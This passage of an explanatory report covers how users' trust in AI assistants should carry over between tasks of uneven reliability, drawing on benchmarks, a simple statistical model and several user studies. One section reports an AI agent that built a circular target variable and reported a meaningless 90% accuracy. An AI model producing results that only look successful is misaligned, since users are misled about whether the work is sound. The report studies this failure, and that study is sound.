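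In OpenAI's tables, the Claude models Fable 5 and Opus 5 had almost the same overall index score, at 62.1 and 63.1, but their strengths differed. Fable 5 led on research mathematics, 87.8% to 73.2%, while Opus 5 led on Terminal-Bench Science, 30.0% to 21.4%. More recently, Fable 5.2 overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on many tests, but Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO* reports that Carbon still led on business workflows, 53.9% to 51.4%.

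The studies of general ability also include only abilities that somebody has tested. Most tests use tasks whose answers a program can mark, which leaves out much of what the agents did badly in the research projects. Each score is an average over many questions, so it can hide failures on individual questions, even easy ones.

It is hard for users to find out where an assistant is weak. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues in economic terms that how much people gain from an AI depends on both its average quality and whether they can find the areas where it is reliable. By this reasoning, an assistant that failed only at day plans could be more useful than one that was better on average but failed unpredictably.

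### How quickly a learned profile goes out of date

A user who has learned an assistant's strengths and weaknesses may not be able to use that knowledge for long. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala, counted 12 new models from Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026. That brought the total since January to 44, or nearly one a week. Users don't have to keep up with all of them, and some are cheaper variants of the same release, but OpenAI alone released 14 of the 44.

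Upgrades change some abilities much more than others. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the failure rate on the research mathematics fell from 17% to 2.4%, while the score on the life sciences test rose by less than half a point. According to Hindustan Times, Fable 5.1 scored 27.6% on a test of controlling a simulated two-armed robot, and Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%. On a programming test, the score rose from 56.3% to 69.9%. Someone who had learned in September not to use Fable for robotics would have been much too pessimistic by mid-November.

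An upgrade can also make an assistant worse at some tasks. Artificial Analysis found that GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of OpenAI's two November models, scored two points higher than GPT-6.1 Sol on its overall index but 14 points lower on a test of answering questions about software, because it left out key facts more often. A customer who read only that the new model was better overall would have no reason to check those answers more carefully. GPT-6.2 Astra scored five points higher than GPT-6 Astra overall, but no higher on Artificial Analysis's coding index.

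Long experience can make such a change harder to notice. The user described at the start of this report holds his estimate of 70% as firmly as if he had counted 70 right answers out of 100. If an upgrade lowered the assistant's accuracy on that kind of question to 56%, about 11 of its next 20 answers would be right, bringing his total to about 81 out of 120. Even if he checked every answer and counted perfectly, he would still expect it to be right about 68% of the time, which is 12 points too high. If he knew that the model had changed, he could give his old count less weight, but to do this well he would need to know which of its abilities had changed.

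## How much should trust carry over?

Some trust should carry over from one task to another, but often only a little. Good work on one task is weak evidence that an assistant is good in general, and a generally good assistant is more likely to do the next task well. If the assistant's abilities vary between tasks about twice as much as its general quality might differ from what the user expected, about a fifth of what she learns on one task should carry over to another. She would lose very little by ignoring that fifth, but could lose much more by trusting the assistant equally with every task.

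### Starting afresh

An assistant's performance may vary between tasks, which is a reason to carry over less trust from one task to the next. Biswas and colleagues took starting afresh as their standard of rationality for this reason, but it doesn't justify ignoring the earlier task entirely.

Suppose the student tries two unfamiliar chatbots on ten grammar questions each. One gets nine right and the other gets three. She now wants a day plan and can ask only one of them. If she even slightly prefers the one that got nine right, she is carrying over some trust from grammar to planning, which seems reasonable. Ignoring the grammar results would be right only if she thought they were no evidence of how well the chatbots plan.

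It is also unclear what expectation she would go back to. If she expects any chatbot to get 60% of a new kind of request right, she probably bases that on how chatbots have handled other requests. Someone who never generalised from one task to another would have little basis for a first expectation.

### How large the share should be

A simple model gives the right share under stated assumptions. It splits an assistant's accuracy on a task into three parts:

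accuracy on a task = what the user expected + general deviation + task-specific deviation

The general deviation is how much better or worse the assistant is at everything than she expected. The task-specific deviation is how much better or worse it is at this task in particular, and is unrelated from one task to the next. Suppose the standard deviations are 10 points for the general part and 20 for the task-specific part, so the variances are 100 and 400.

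The student expects 60% on every task and then learns that the assistant's accuracy on photographs is 90%. She cannot see how much of the 30-point surprise is general, but her best estimate is the general part's share of the total variance:

share = 100 ÷ (100 + 400) = 0.20

She should therefore raise her expectation for day plans by a fifth of 30 points, from 60% to 66%.

If she has seen only ten answers, some of the surprise may be luck. For an assistant that is right 60% of the time, the score on ten questions has a variance of 60 × 40 ÷ 10 = 240. The share that carries over falls to 100 ÷ (100 + 400 + 240), or about 0.135. Nine right answers out of ten should therefore raise her expectation for day plans to about 64%. Her expectation for photographs should rise to about 80%, rather than 90%, to allow for luck. The 4-point rise for day plans is a fifth of the 20-point rise for photographs,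 so the share is still 0.20 when she measures it from her revised belief about photographs, as Biswas and colleagues did.

A result on one task should change a user's trust on another only to the extent that it differs from what the user expected. If the student had expected the assistant to get 90% right on photographs and 50% on day plans, and it got 90% of the photographs right, she would have learned nothing new about its general quality and should still expect 50% on day plans.

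Experience on several tasks justifies more carryover than experience on one. If the user knows the assistant's accuracy on two tasks, her estimate for a new task should move a third of the way from her original expectation towards the average of the two. With four tasks it should move half the way, and with 16 it should move four fifths. A long-time user may therefore have good reason to hold a firm general opinion of an assistant, although its accuracy on any new task could still be 20 points higher or lower than that opinion suggests.

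All these figures depend on the two standard deviations, which are assumptions. The table shows how the results change under different standard deviations for a user who expects 60% accuracy and sees nine right answers out of ten on another task.

| General standard deviation | Task-specific standard deviation | Share if accuracy is known | Share after ten answers | Expectation for the next task |
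|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 61% |
| 10 | 20 | 0.20 | 0.135 | 64% |
| 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 72% |
| 20 | 10 | 0.80 | 0.54 | 76% |

The general part is the user's uncertainty about this assistant's overall quality. It should be large for someone trying a chatbot from a company she has never heard of, and small for someone who already knows hers is among the best. Trust based on the same ten answers should therefore carry over more for the first person, even if the two assistants are equally uneven. A larger share should also carry over between similar tasks.

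### Did people carry over too much?

In the experiment, the main estimates of 3.0 and 4.3 are higher than the model's 2 points for every 10, and the within-person estimate of 0.4 is lower. All three have the biases described earlier.

The random order of the tasks allows a better comparison. In the model, people who come to their second task from pictures, where the AI got 90% right, should expect about 8 points more from the AI than people who come from grammar, where it got 30% right. On the third task, the order of the first two should make no difference, because someone who does travel planning last, for example, has already seen both grammar and pictures and has no reason to give more weight to whichever came second. The published analysis combines the second and third tasks, so the predicted difference is about 4 points. The actual difference was about 5 points, or between 3 and 8 allowing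 for the margin of error.

On these assumptions, participants carried over about as much as they should have. But under the model, the right difference would be only about 1 point if the general standard deviation were 5 points, and about 12 if it were 20. The same behaviour would look excessive in the first case and much too cautious in the second. To settle this, the researchers would need to know how closely participants thought the three abilities were related. Before the first task, they could have asked participants what they would expect of the travel plans if the AI did well or badly on grammar.

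Under the original assumptions, it makes little difference whether people carry over the ideal share or none. If the student always starts a new task at 60%, her first expectation will typically be wrong by about 22.4 points (the square root of the average squared error). If she carries over the ideal share from ten answers on another task, it will still be wrong by about 22.1 points. Carrying over twice the ideal share is exactly as good as carrying over nothing, so carrying over even the highest share estimated from the experiment would do almost no harm. But if she assumes that the new task will go as well as the last ten answers, she will typically be wrong by about 32 points.

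### What the independence axiom requires

Erlei and colleagues describe carryover as a violation of choice independence, and both they and Biswas and colleagues, in the bilingual writing experiment, link this principle to the independence axiom of decision theory. The axiom is one of the assumptions behind expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk. It concerns preferences between lotteries, meaning options whose possible results have known probabilities:

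if X is better than Y, then a chance p of X, and otherwise Z, is better than the same chance p of Y, and otherwise Z

For example, suppose the student prefers £10 for certain to a coin toss for £18. She should then also prefer "£10 if it rains tomorrow, and a cinema ticket if it doesn't" to "the coin toss if it rains tomorrow, and a cinema ticket if it doesn't". Both offers include the same ticket on the same condition, so the ticket gives her no reason to change her mind.

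The axiom takes her probabilities as given. Suppose she gets 57% of her own day plans right and expects the chatbot to get 60% right, so she lets it plan her day. She then sees it get only three of ten grammar questions right. In the model, her expectation for its day plans should fall to about 56%, and she should start planning her own days. She still wants whichever plan is more likely to be right, and has only changed her estimate of how likely the chatbot's plans are to be right.

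Choice independence applies only when one task carries no information about the other. The bilingual study gives the example of a journalist whose assistant struggles with Spanish idioms. Its claim that a rational writer would judge each language separately assumes that the assistant's work in Spanish carries no information about its work in English. Judging the languages separately makes sense for idioms, but if the assistant had invented a quotation in Spanish, the journalist would have reason to check its English quotations too.

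The axiom matters when a person's choices change but her beliefs stay the same. Erlei and colleagues paid participants for a forecast drawn at random. If the draw could fall on either crop, a forecaster would face the kind of mixed lottery that the axiom describes, and errors on one crop would give her a reason to change her choice for the other only if they changed what she expected there. In the version with rare disturbances, participants used the AI less for the easy crop, although their estimates of its accuracy there hardly differed. This may violate the axiom, but the researchers asked about the forecasts' average error, and participants might also have worried about an occasional very large error.

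Biswas and colleagues write in the bilingual study that violations of choice independence could come from biased learning or biased choosing. They think biased choosing might improve with experience, while biased learning would keep people from finding out that they were wrong. A third possibility is that people draw correct conclusions about one task from another and then choose sensibly.

### When the second task has its own record

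Carryover is much harder to defend when the user already knows how well the assistant does the second task. The student may reasonably use the assistant's grammar to guess how good its day plans will be, but once she has checked 100 of those plans, she can learn almost nothing more about them from its grammar.

The same model shows how quickly grammar results stop being useful for judging the assistant's day plans as the student checks more of those plans. In the table, the assistant has done 30 points better or worse than expected on ten grammar questions, and the number of day plans the student has checked varies.

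| Day plans already checked | How far the grammar result should move her expectation for day plans |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4.1 points |
| 10 | 1.3 points |
| 30 | 0.6 points |
| 100 | 0.2 points |

Participants in the crop experiment had already seen 30 rounds of the AI's forecasts, so they were in much the same position as someone who had checked 30 plans. During practice, they could also look back at the first 20 rounds and a graph of the AI's errors at any time. Yet when the AI was bad at the hard crop, they used it for the easy crop 11 percentage points less often. The table applies only roughly, because forecasts can be wrong by different amounts, rather than simply right or wrong. Even so, a drop of that size is hard to justify when the AI's performance on the hard crop could add so little to what participants already knew.

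The best reason for participants to distrust the AI on the easy crop was that it might have a hidden fault. In the version with small, constant disturbances, half of the bad AI's forecasts for the hard crop were off by an extra 30 units, and a participant might have wondered whether the same thing could happen with the easy crop. Thirty good forecasts would not rule that out, because a fault that occurred one time in 20 would not appear in 30 rounds about 21% of the time. But such a fault would raise the AI's average error only from about 2.5 units to about 4, while participants' own forecasts were off by about 8, so the average participant should have kept using the AI. The choice was closer for the best forecasters, who were nearly as accurate as the AI.

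The experiment therefore gives good evidence that carryover can be a mistake, though not an expensive one in this case. If the people who stopped using the AI were average forecasters, an 11-point drop in use added about 0.65 units to the average error, which cost less than 2% of the maximum payment. Participants lost several times as much by using the AI too little even when it was good at both crops. They made about half of the easy-crop forecasts themselves, which added about 3 units of error per forecast.

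Carryover helped one group. When the AI was bad at the easy crop and disturbances were rare, participants used it 11 points more for the hard crop, where its forecasts were about 11 units more accurate than theirs. By the same rough calculation, this improved their forecasts by about 1.2 units on average, though they may have reasoned no better than the people who used the AI less.

### The price of one level of trust

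Small amounts of carryover do little damage, but with complete carryover, a user trusts the assistant equally on every task. Suppose the assistant has the accuracies from the experiment by Biswas and colleagues, and a user who gets 65% right on her own brings it equal numbers of each kind of request.

| What she hands over | Grammar | Travel plans | Pictures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% |
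| Everything | 30% | 60% | 90% | 60% |
| Only the pictures | 65% | 65% | 90% | 73.3% |

If she knows only that the assistant is right 60% of the time overall, she will do everything herself, because she is right 65% of the time on her own. Her belief is correct on average, but she gets 8.3 fewer answers right in every 100 than if she handed over only the pictures. If she slightly overestimates the assistant and expects 66%, she will hand over all three tasks and get only 60% right. A six-point change in her estimate therefore reverses her decision on every task.

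Her own abilities are probably uneven too, which can either hide the problem or make it worse. Suppose she knows exactly how accurate she is on each task and correctly puts the assistant's average at 60%. If she gets 80% right on grammar, 65% on travel and 50% on pictures, she hands over only the pictures and averages 78.3%, the best possible result. If her scores on grammar and pictures are swapped, she hands over only the grammar, which the assistant does worst, and averages 58.3%. She would have averaged 65% by doing everything herself and 68.3% by handing over only the pictures.

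A firm cannot solve this problem by running more copies of one assistant, because every copy has the same weaknesses. *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economics paper that models firms, argues that a human team can outcompete a more competent AI because people differ more in their strengths than copies of an AI do.

The cost also appears in the quality of a user's predictions, whether or not she acts on them. The Brier score measures this by taking the probability she gave to a right answer, subtracting 1 if the answer was right or 0 if it was wrong, and squaring the result. Lower scores are better. For a belief b and a true accuracy a, both between 0 and 1, the average score is:

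a × (1 − a) + (b − a)²

The first part reflects chance, since even a user who knows the assistant's exact accuracy on a task cannot tell which answers will be wrong. The second part is the penalty for misjudging that accuracy. Someone who expects 60% accuracy on every task scores 0.30 for grammar, 0.24 for travel and 0.18 for pictures, an average of 0.24. Someone who knows all three accuracies scores 0.21, 0.24 and 0.09, an average of 0.18. A user who knew nothing and always said 50% would score 0.25, so knowing only the assistant's overall accuracy improves the average score by just 0.01.

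The difference of 0.06 between the informed user and the user with one belief equals the variance of the assistant's accuracy across the three tasks. If the accuracies were 50%, 60% and 70%, the difference would shrink to less than 0.01, and handing over only the pictures would give the user 66.7% instead of 65%. Using one level of trust for everything is therefore a reasonable shortcut when the assistant's accuracy is similar across tasks, but a poor one when it varies widely.

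### Knowing where an assistant works

The economist Joshua Gans studies the same problem in a more general setting in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*. He places tasks along a line. The AI has the correct answers at scattered points on the line and estimates everything in between. Its estimates are good near these points and worst in the middle of a wide gap.

A perfect answer is worth 1 to the user, and an answer with more error than she can tolerate is worse than not using the AI. A "blind" user knows only the average error, so she must use the AI for everything or for nothing. A "calibrated" user knows the likely error on each task and uses the AI only when that error is small enough. The table shows the average value each user gets per task, calculated from the paper's formulas.

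| Error she can tolerate, relative to the AI's average error | Blind user | Calibrated user |
|---|---|---|
| Half | 0 | 0.18 |
| Equal | 0 | 0.34 |
| Double | 0.50 | 0.55 |

Knowing where the AI works helps a user most when its average error is at the limit of what she can tolerate. At that point, a blind user gains nothing from the AI, while a calibrated user gains about a third of what a perfect AI would give her. Telling tasks apart helps much less once the AI is good enough to use for everything. The user's tolerance depends on what is at stake, so the same person might sensibly trust an assistant for all her restaurant suggestions but need to know exactly where it is reliable before she asks it about medicines.

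Gans also shows why a published average may make an AI look more reliable than its users find it. He compares the AI to a bridge with spans of 2 and 8 metres, where longer spans are more dangerous. The average span is 5 metres, but someone walking across spends 80% of her time on the longer one, so the average weighted by her time is 6.8 metres. Similarly, a test that samples every gap in the AI's knowledge equally underweights the wide gaps, where more of a user's questions fall. In his basic model, users experience twice the average error that such a test would show.

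The calibrated user in this model is idealized because she sees the AI's likely error before she decides. Real users have to learn from an assistant's answers where it is reliable, and Gans finds that this learning is slow when tasks differ in many ways or when reliability changes sharply between similar tasks.

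## Do experts judge a chatbot better outside their own field?

Expertise in one field probably makes people only slightly better at judging a chatbot in other fields. Experts catch mistakes in their own field that other people miss, and people use a machine's performance on familiar material to decide how far to trust it on unfamiliar material. But this makes their trust more accurate only if the machine's abilities in the two areas are related. Professionals who use AI for work outside their field can produce much better work than they could alone without becoming better judges of what the AI can do.

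### Wary everywhere, or only at home

A tax lawyer who finds two invented court cases in a chatbot's answer might then check everything it tells her, including its advice about her sore knee. Or she might believe the knee advice because she can't see anything wrong with it. The novelist Michael Crichton called the second pattern "Gell-Mann amnesia", after the physicist Murray Gell-Mann. He described a newspaper reader who finds an article on his own subject full of errors, then turns the page and believes an article on a subject he knows little about.

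The lawyer could behave like Crichton's reader without forgetting anything. Suppose the chatbot answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly in each of tax and medicine, and she notices 90% of its mistakes about tax but only 10% of its mistakes about medicine. She will find 18 mistakes in tax and two in medicine. If she assumes that every answer she can't fault is correct, she will think the chatbot is right 82% of the time about tax and 98% of the time about medicine. Each medical answer that looks fine also makes the mistakes she found in tax seem less relevant to medicine.

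She may also ask harder questions about tax than about medicine. A chatbot that fails on an obscure exemption might still give good advice about a sore knee, and then she would be right to trust it more on medicine.

Even an expert who reasoned perfectly might learn little about a chatbot's accuracy in other fields from its accuracy in her own. In this report's earlier model, abilities vary between tasks twice as much as general quality does, and a user who carries over nothing is typically wrong about a new task by 22.4 points. If the lawyer knew the chatbot's exact accuracy on tax and carried over the ideal share of what she learned, her estimate for medicine would still be wrong by about 21.9 points. If general quality varied twice as much as the abilities did, her error would fall to about 13.4 points, and her expertise would help her much more.

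### Familiar shapes and invented ones

Pareek, Velloso and Goncalves (2024), in *Trust Development and Repair in AI-Assisted Decision-Making during Complementary Expertise*, tested how an AI's performance on things people know affects their trust in it on things they don't. Half of the 300 participants judged the names an AI gave to pictures of shapes, and the other half judged the names it gave to pictures of animals. Some pictures showed familiar shapes (circles, rectangles and triangles) or familiar animals, such as cats, dogs and horses. The rest showed obscure animals, such as the markhor and the perentie, or shapes the researchers had invented, with names like "Pyrangle".

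The researchers scripted the AI's answers. Each participant judged its answers for 30 pictures, half of them familiar, in three phases of ten. The AI named 80% of the pictures correctly in the first phase, 20% in the second and 80% in the third. After each answer, participants recorded whether they thought it was right and how confident they were, but they received no feedback. After each phase, they rated their overall trust in the AI from 1 to 7 on a 12-item questionnaire.

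Participants judged the AI's answers correctly 99.7% of the time for familiar shapes and 90.4% of the time for familiar animals. For unfamiliar shapes and animals, they were right 50% and 49% of the time, no better than guessing.

Participants were more likely to accept the AI's name for an unfamiliar picture if the AI had named the previous, familiar picture correctly. For shapes, the odds were 1.62 times as high. Someone who accepted half the names after a mistake would therefore accept about 62% after a correct answer. For animals, the figure would be 61% or 64%, depending on which of two conflicting published numbers is used. Most participants also said they had used the familiar pictures as a guide to the unfamiliar ones.

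This is evidence against amnesia, at least over a short time. The typical session lasted 14 minutes and mixed familiar and unfamiliar pictures, whereas the lawyer might ask about her knee weeks after finding the invented cases. The AI's mistakes were also glaring, such as calling a rectangle a triangle, while mistakes in an expert's own field may be subtler. One participant lost trust in the AI again when it misidentified "something as easy as a cow", which fits the earlier finding that mistakes on easy tasks can damage trust more.

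The result also doesn't show how much difference a single mistake makes. The AI made most of its mistakes in the second phase, so a wrong answer on a familiar picture usually came amid other wrong answers. The published analysis doesn't separate the effect of the last answer from the effect of the earlier ones. Both kinds of picture also involved the same job, so this was carryover between very similar tasks.

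Pareek and colleagues describe participants as calibrating their trust, but this did not help them much, since they still judged only about half of the unfamiliar answers correctly. If the AI's accuracy on unfamiliar pictures matched its overall accuracy, someone who accepted every name in the good phases and rejected every name in the bad one would have been right 80% of the time.

Pareek and colleagues also did not test an AI that was good at familiar pictures but bad at unfamiliar ones. They acknowledge that with such an AI, the same habit could produce undeserved trust or distrust. *You Complete Me* describes earlier experiments that did vary how much an AI's expertise overlapped with the user's, from complete overlap to strengths in entirely different areas.

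### Winning trust back

After the bad phase, average trust fell from 3.94 to 3.20 among people judging shapes and from 4.42 to 3.72 among people judging animals. Both drops are about 0.7 standard deviations.

Before the third phase, four fifths of participants read one of four messages from the AI: an apology, a denial of responsibility, a promise to do better, or an announcement of an update to its underlying model. The rest read no message. The AI's accuracy then rose by the same amount for everyone. The table shows how much each message changed final trust compared with no message, calculated from the published comparisons.

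| Message | Shapes | Animals |
|---|---|---|
| Model update | +0.71 | +0.72 |
| Apology | +0.32 | +0.26 |
| Promise | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Denial | −0.24 | −0.34 |

The model update was the only message that clearly restored more trust than no message, and it raised trust above its level in the first phase. Without a message, trust recovered only partly. The apology clearly worked better than the denial, which made some participants think the AI was trying to deceive them. With only 30 people reading each message in each task, the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

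The update message didn't specify which pictures the AI had become better at naming. A real announcement could similarly restore an expert's trust in a chatbot across every field, including ones where she can't tell whether it has improved. But participants rated their trust in the AI as a whole, so the ratings don't show whether the messages made them more willing to accept its names for unfamiliar pictures.

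### Consultants doing data science

Participants in the picture experiment were experts only at something most adults can do, such as recognising a circle. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues studied professionals doing difficult work outside their field. In 2024 they recruited consultants at the Boston Consulting Group, the firm that took part in the first "jagged frontier" experiment. Each consultant did two of three data-science tasks: cleaning data with code, finding faults in a statistical analysis and predicting football results.

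Half the consultants, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 and had a short training session on it. The others had training on websites that programmers use, such as Stack Overflow. GPT-4 could not complete any of the tasks correctly by itself. Among the 487 people who finished, those with GPT-4 scored 49 percentage points higher on coding, 20 higher on statistics and 18 higher on prediction. They did about as well on coding as professional data scientists working without AI.

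But they had not learned enough to check such work on their own. In a survey afterwards, they answered technical questions without GPT-4 no better than the other group did.

The same survey asked everyone to estimate GPT-4's chances of solving seven problems, most of which had little to do with data science. GPT-4 failed at four of them, including choosing a move in noughts and crosses and drawing the word "hello" with symbols. On those four, the consultants who had used GPT-4 rated its chances 5 to 10 points higher than the others did. On two of the three problems it could solve, the groups gave similar estimates. Wiles and colleagues had instead expected experience with GPT-4 to help people predict what it could do.

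These results are good evidence of carryover because the researchers randomly assigned who used GPT-4. Good results in data science seem to have raised people's expectations of GPT-4 on unrelated tasks, including ones where it failed. The training session may account for some of the rise, since it covered how to get good answers from the tool. Because no group used GPT-4 for ordinary consulting work, the experiment can't show whether success outside one's field causes more overconfidence than success within it.

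### Editing without knowing what good work looks like

The benefit of using AI outside one's field also depends on how distant the new work is. In an experiment described in *The GenAI Wall Effect*, Vendraminelli, DosSantos and colleagues (2025) asked three groups of employees at a large British company to plan and then write an article for its website, and randomly chose who could use an AI tool. Company executives scored the 78 participants on a scale from 1 to 5, and Harvard Business Review's *Gen AI Won’t Make Your Employees Experts* (2026) reports the average scores.

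| Group | Plan without AI | Plan with AI | Article with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website writers | 3.82 | 4.12 | 3.96 |
| Marketing specialists | 3.04 | 4.18 | 3.92 |
| Technology specialists | 3.02 | 4.05 | 3.38 |

With AI, all three groups wrote similarly good plans. The marketing specialists also wrote articles almost as good as the regular writers', but the technology specialists did not. Their articles scored 3.42 without AI, and using AI did not raise that score.

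Interviews suggest that the technology specialists had trouble judging the AI's drafts. *Hitting the 'GenAI wall'* (Candelon and Bojinov, 2026) reports that they edited articles as if they were technical documents. They removed persuasive language, cut the text below its best length for search engines and deleted passages that invited readers to act. One data scientist, who had never written such an article, admitted that he "added random stuff" to make his sound more like marketing. But Harvard Business Review reports that many technology specialists pasted in the AI's suggestions. Both mistakes can result from not knowing what a good article looks like.

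An expert may apply the standards of her own field to another, as well as carrying over her trust or distrust of the AI. For example, brevity is useful in a software manual, but someone who applies the same rule to an advertisement may reject the chatbot's best work. An expert who catches the chatbot's errors in her own field may therefore look for the wrong ones in another.

The study provides only indirect evidence on trust, because it measured the quality of people's work rather than what they expected of the AI. Its 78 participants were divided among three occupations, with and without AI, so each average comes from only about 13 people. The technology specialists did no technical work with the tool, so the researchers could not compare how well the same people judged it in their own field and outside it.

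### Experts and novices in one field

Most studies of expertise compare experts with other people on a single kind of task. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020) did this with an insect-identification system. People who knew about insects trusted it less if they saw its errors early, while novices relied on it too much because they could not spot the errors. Gaube and colleagues (2021) gave doctors chest X-rays with diagnostic advice. Radiologists rated the advice lower when it was labelled as coming from an AI, but doctors with less expertise in X-rays did not. Wrong advice made diagnoses less accurate whether it was attributed to an AI or a person.

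Neither study tests carryover, because participants judged only one kind of work. Radiologists may be warier of an AI's advice on X-rays because they know its weaknesses there, or because they are sceptical of AI in general. Only general scepticism would be likely to make them distrust a chatbot's tax advice too.

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) shows how much experts can differ within one field. The researchers gave 20 professionals at a technology company 30 minutes with an AI agent to build a program that predicted which employees would leave their jobs. The data did not record who had left. In the researchers' own trials, the agent invented a substitute for that record from some of the information in the data, then used the same information to predict it, so the resulting accuracy of about 90% was meaningless.

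The researchers then tested how well participants understood what they had made. The eight who knew most about data science (the experts) averaged 51%, and the others (the novices) averaged 22%. Two experts and no novices realised that the program's reasoning was circular. But three experts scored zero, and the low-scoring experts had left most of the work to the agent. One gave it the whole job and ran out of time before he could review the result.

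Expertise therefore helps only when experts check the AI's work, and many people don't. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) cites a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without verifying it. A lawyer who doesn't check the cases a chatbot cites won't notice errors that could make them more cautious about its medical answers.

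### What can be mistaken for expertise

In the study by Ma and colleagues, people with more expertise tended to trust AI more with data science, with a correlation of 0.51. The sample was small, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.8. The expertise score combined years of experience, how confident people felt, and how often they did such work with AI, so the correlation may come partly from practice with AI rather than from knowledge of data science.

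People who know a field can check an AI's answers, but confidence in their own ability also affects whether they want those answers at all, as it did in the experiment with grammar, travel and picture questions. A doctor might refuse a chatbot's help with a diagnosis because she expects to do better herself, then accept its legal advice because she knows no law. She would seem to have forgotten her doubts about the chatbot, although her opinion of it might be the same in both fields.

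The picture experiment can't separate knowledge from confidence, because they changed together. Participants' average confidence in their judgements was 99 out of 100 for familiar shapes and 43 for invented ones.

Expertise in AI tools is separate from expertise in a field such as law or medicine. In *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025), people who considered themselves more expert in AI tools trusted language models more, both to perform well and to behave morally.

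Practice with an assistant may also matter. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey, found that how much people used language models predicted their trust in the models' information better than anything else it measured. Regular users trusted that information more on every topic. Using a chatbot may make people trust it, or people who already trust it may use it more. In either case, researchers who compared doctors who often use chatbots with other people who rarely do could mistake a difference linked to chatbot use for an effect of medical training.

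A person's readiness to trust machines can also be confused with expertise. In the picture experiment, this readiness mattered most at the start, when each extra point on a five-point measure of it went with about 0.65 to 0.68 points more trust after the first phase. After the AI performed poorly, readiness made no clear difference beyond its effect on that initial trust.

### The same person in two fields

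Comparing the same person's judgments in different fields removes several of these problems, because her knowledge of AI, practice with the chatbot and general readiness to trust machines are much the same whether she asks about tax or medicine. Her confidence still changes with the subject, so researchers would have to measure it in each field.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) collected some of the data needed to answer this question. Its participants reported how much they had studied physics, logic, probability theory, ethics and public policy. Data like these could show whether bad advice misleads the same person more in subjects she has studied less. In one experiment, participants rated a language model's reliability at 5.4 on average when it was helpful and 4.0 when its help was mixed, compared with 4.3 and 3.8 for a human adviser. But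 a single reliability rating can't show whether mistakes in a subject she knows well lowered her trust in the model's advice on other subjects, and years of study are only a rough measure of whether she can spot a mistake.

People may also give a chatbot different kinds of work inside and outside their field. Participants in *The GenAI Who Knew Too Little* (2026) generally found a chatbot's output credible when it reworked material they had already checked. One was always pleased with its improvements to texts that were "already clear in terms of content". A lawyer might therefore trust a chatbot to polish a contract she wrote but not to diagnose her knee. She might simply trust it more to edit than to supply facts, whatever the field.

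A fair comparison would need the same kind of request in both fields, with similar difficulty, stakes and time to answer. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) similarly argues that earlier studies across fields show that people's views of AI vary between healthcare, finance and law, but not whether people respond in the same way to the same failure when they work with the AI in similar ways.

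Researchers could recruit doctors and lawyers and give everyone the same medical and legal questions. Each question would then be familiar to one group and unfamiliar to the other, which would separate the effect of expertise from differences between medicine and law. The researchers would randomly choose which participants saw the chatbot make mistakes in their own field. They would use mistakes that experts could spot, and check that the participants did spot them.

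As in the carryover test described earlier, the researchers would then ask participants how accurate they expected the chatbot to be in the other field, before showing them any of its answers there. If participants who had seen mistakes expected lower accuracy than the others, their wariness would have spread. To test for forgetting, the researchers would wait a week before asking other participants the same question. If the difference had disappeared by then, people would have generalised at first and later forgotten. If it disappeared only after they had read a series of answers in the unfamiliar field that looked correct, the more likely cause would be that they couldn't spot the chatbot's mistakes there.

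To test whether experts judge the chatbot better, the researchers would also need to vary its accuracy in the two fields separately. Some participants would use a chatbot that was poor in both fields, and others would use one that was poor in their own field but good in the other. Wariness would make expectations more accurate in the first group and less accurate in the second.

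## What helps users adjust their trust task by task?

Few people can check an assistant's work in every field, so they need other ways to find out where it is reliable. Telling users which kinds of work an AI does badly has improved their decisions in some experiments but not in others. An assistant's expressions of doubt about individual answers can help if most of the answers it doubts are wrong. General warnings seem to do little. Users can also test an assistant on a sample of their own requests, and even ten requests of each kind will reveal large differences in reliability.

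A useful remedy has to change trust by different amounts on different tasks. The student at the start of this report expected the assistant to be 70% accurate on grammar, photographs and day plans, but the true figures were 95%, 85% and 30%. Her estimates were off by an average of about 27 percentage points. A warning that lowered all three estimates to 60% would increase the average error to 30 points. A note about day plans that lowered only that estimate, to 40%, would reduce the average error to about 17 points.

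### Telling users where an AI fails

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short descriptions of an AI's weak spots with 225 people. Participants spotted fake hotel reviews, labelled satellite images or identified birds. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answers, and some saw both the answers and the descriptions.

The researchers scripted the AI to get 19 of 20 ordinary items right but only three of the ten from its weak groups, such as very short reviews or two similar kinds of woodpecker. A description appeared beside each of those ten, for example "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

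On reviews and birds, people with descriptions did better than people working alone, but not clearly better than people who saw the AI without descriptions. On satellite images, people working alone already got about 90% right, so an AI that was right 73% of the time could not help them much. The descriptions clearly helped people correct the AI in only one of the six groups where the AI was weak, the woodpeckers, where many people without a description had accepted its wrong answers.

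The fake reviews show how hard it can be to use such information. There were only two possible answers, so when the AI was right 20% of the time, choosing the opposite would have been right 80% of the time. Someone who followed the AI on ordinary reviews and chose the opposite answer on the groups where it was weak would have got 26 out of 30. Participants averaged less than 22, the score they would have got by always following the AI. They knew that the AI was probably wrong on those groups but seem not to have known how to use that knowledge to choose an answer.

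Participants gave similar overall trust ratings with and without descriptions, but a single rating can't show whether they trusted the AI less on the groups where it performed poorly.

In that experiment, the researchers chose the weak groups themselves. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used a program to find them. The program compared people's decisions with the AI's and looked for groups of similar cases where people relied on the AI too much or too little. A language model then described each group in words, and new participants learned the resulting rules in a training session before they started.

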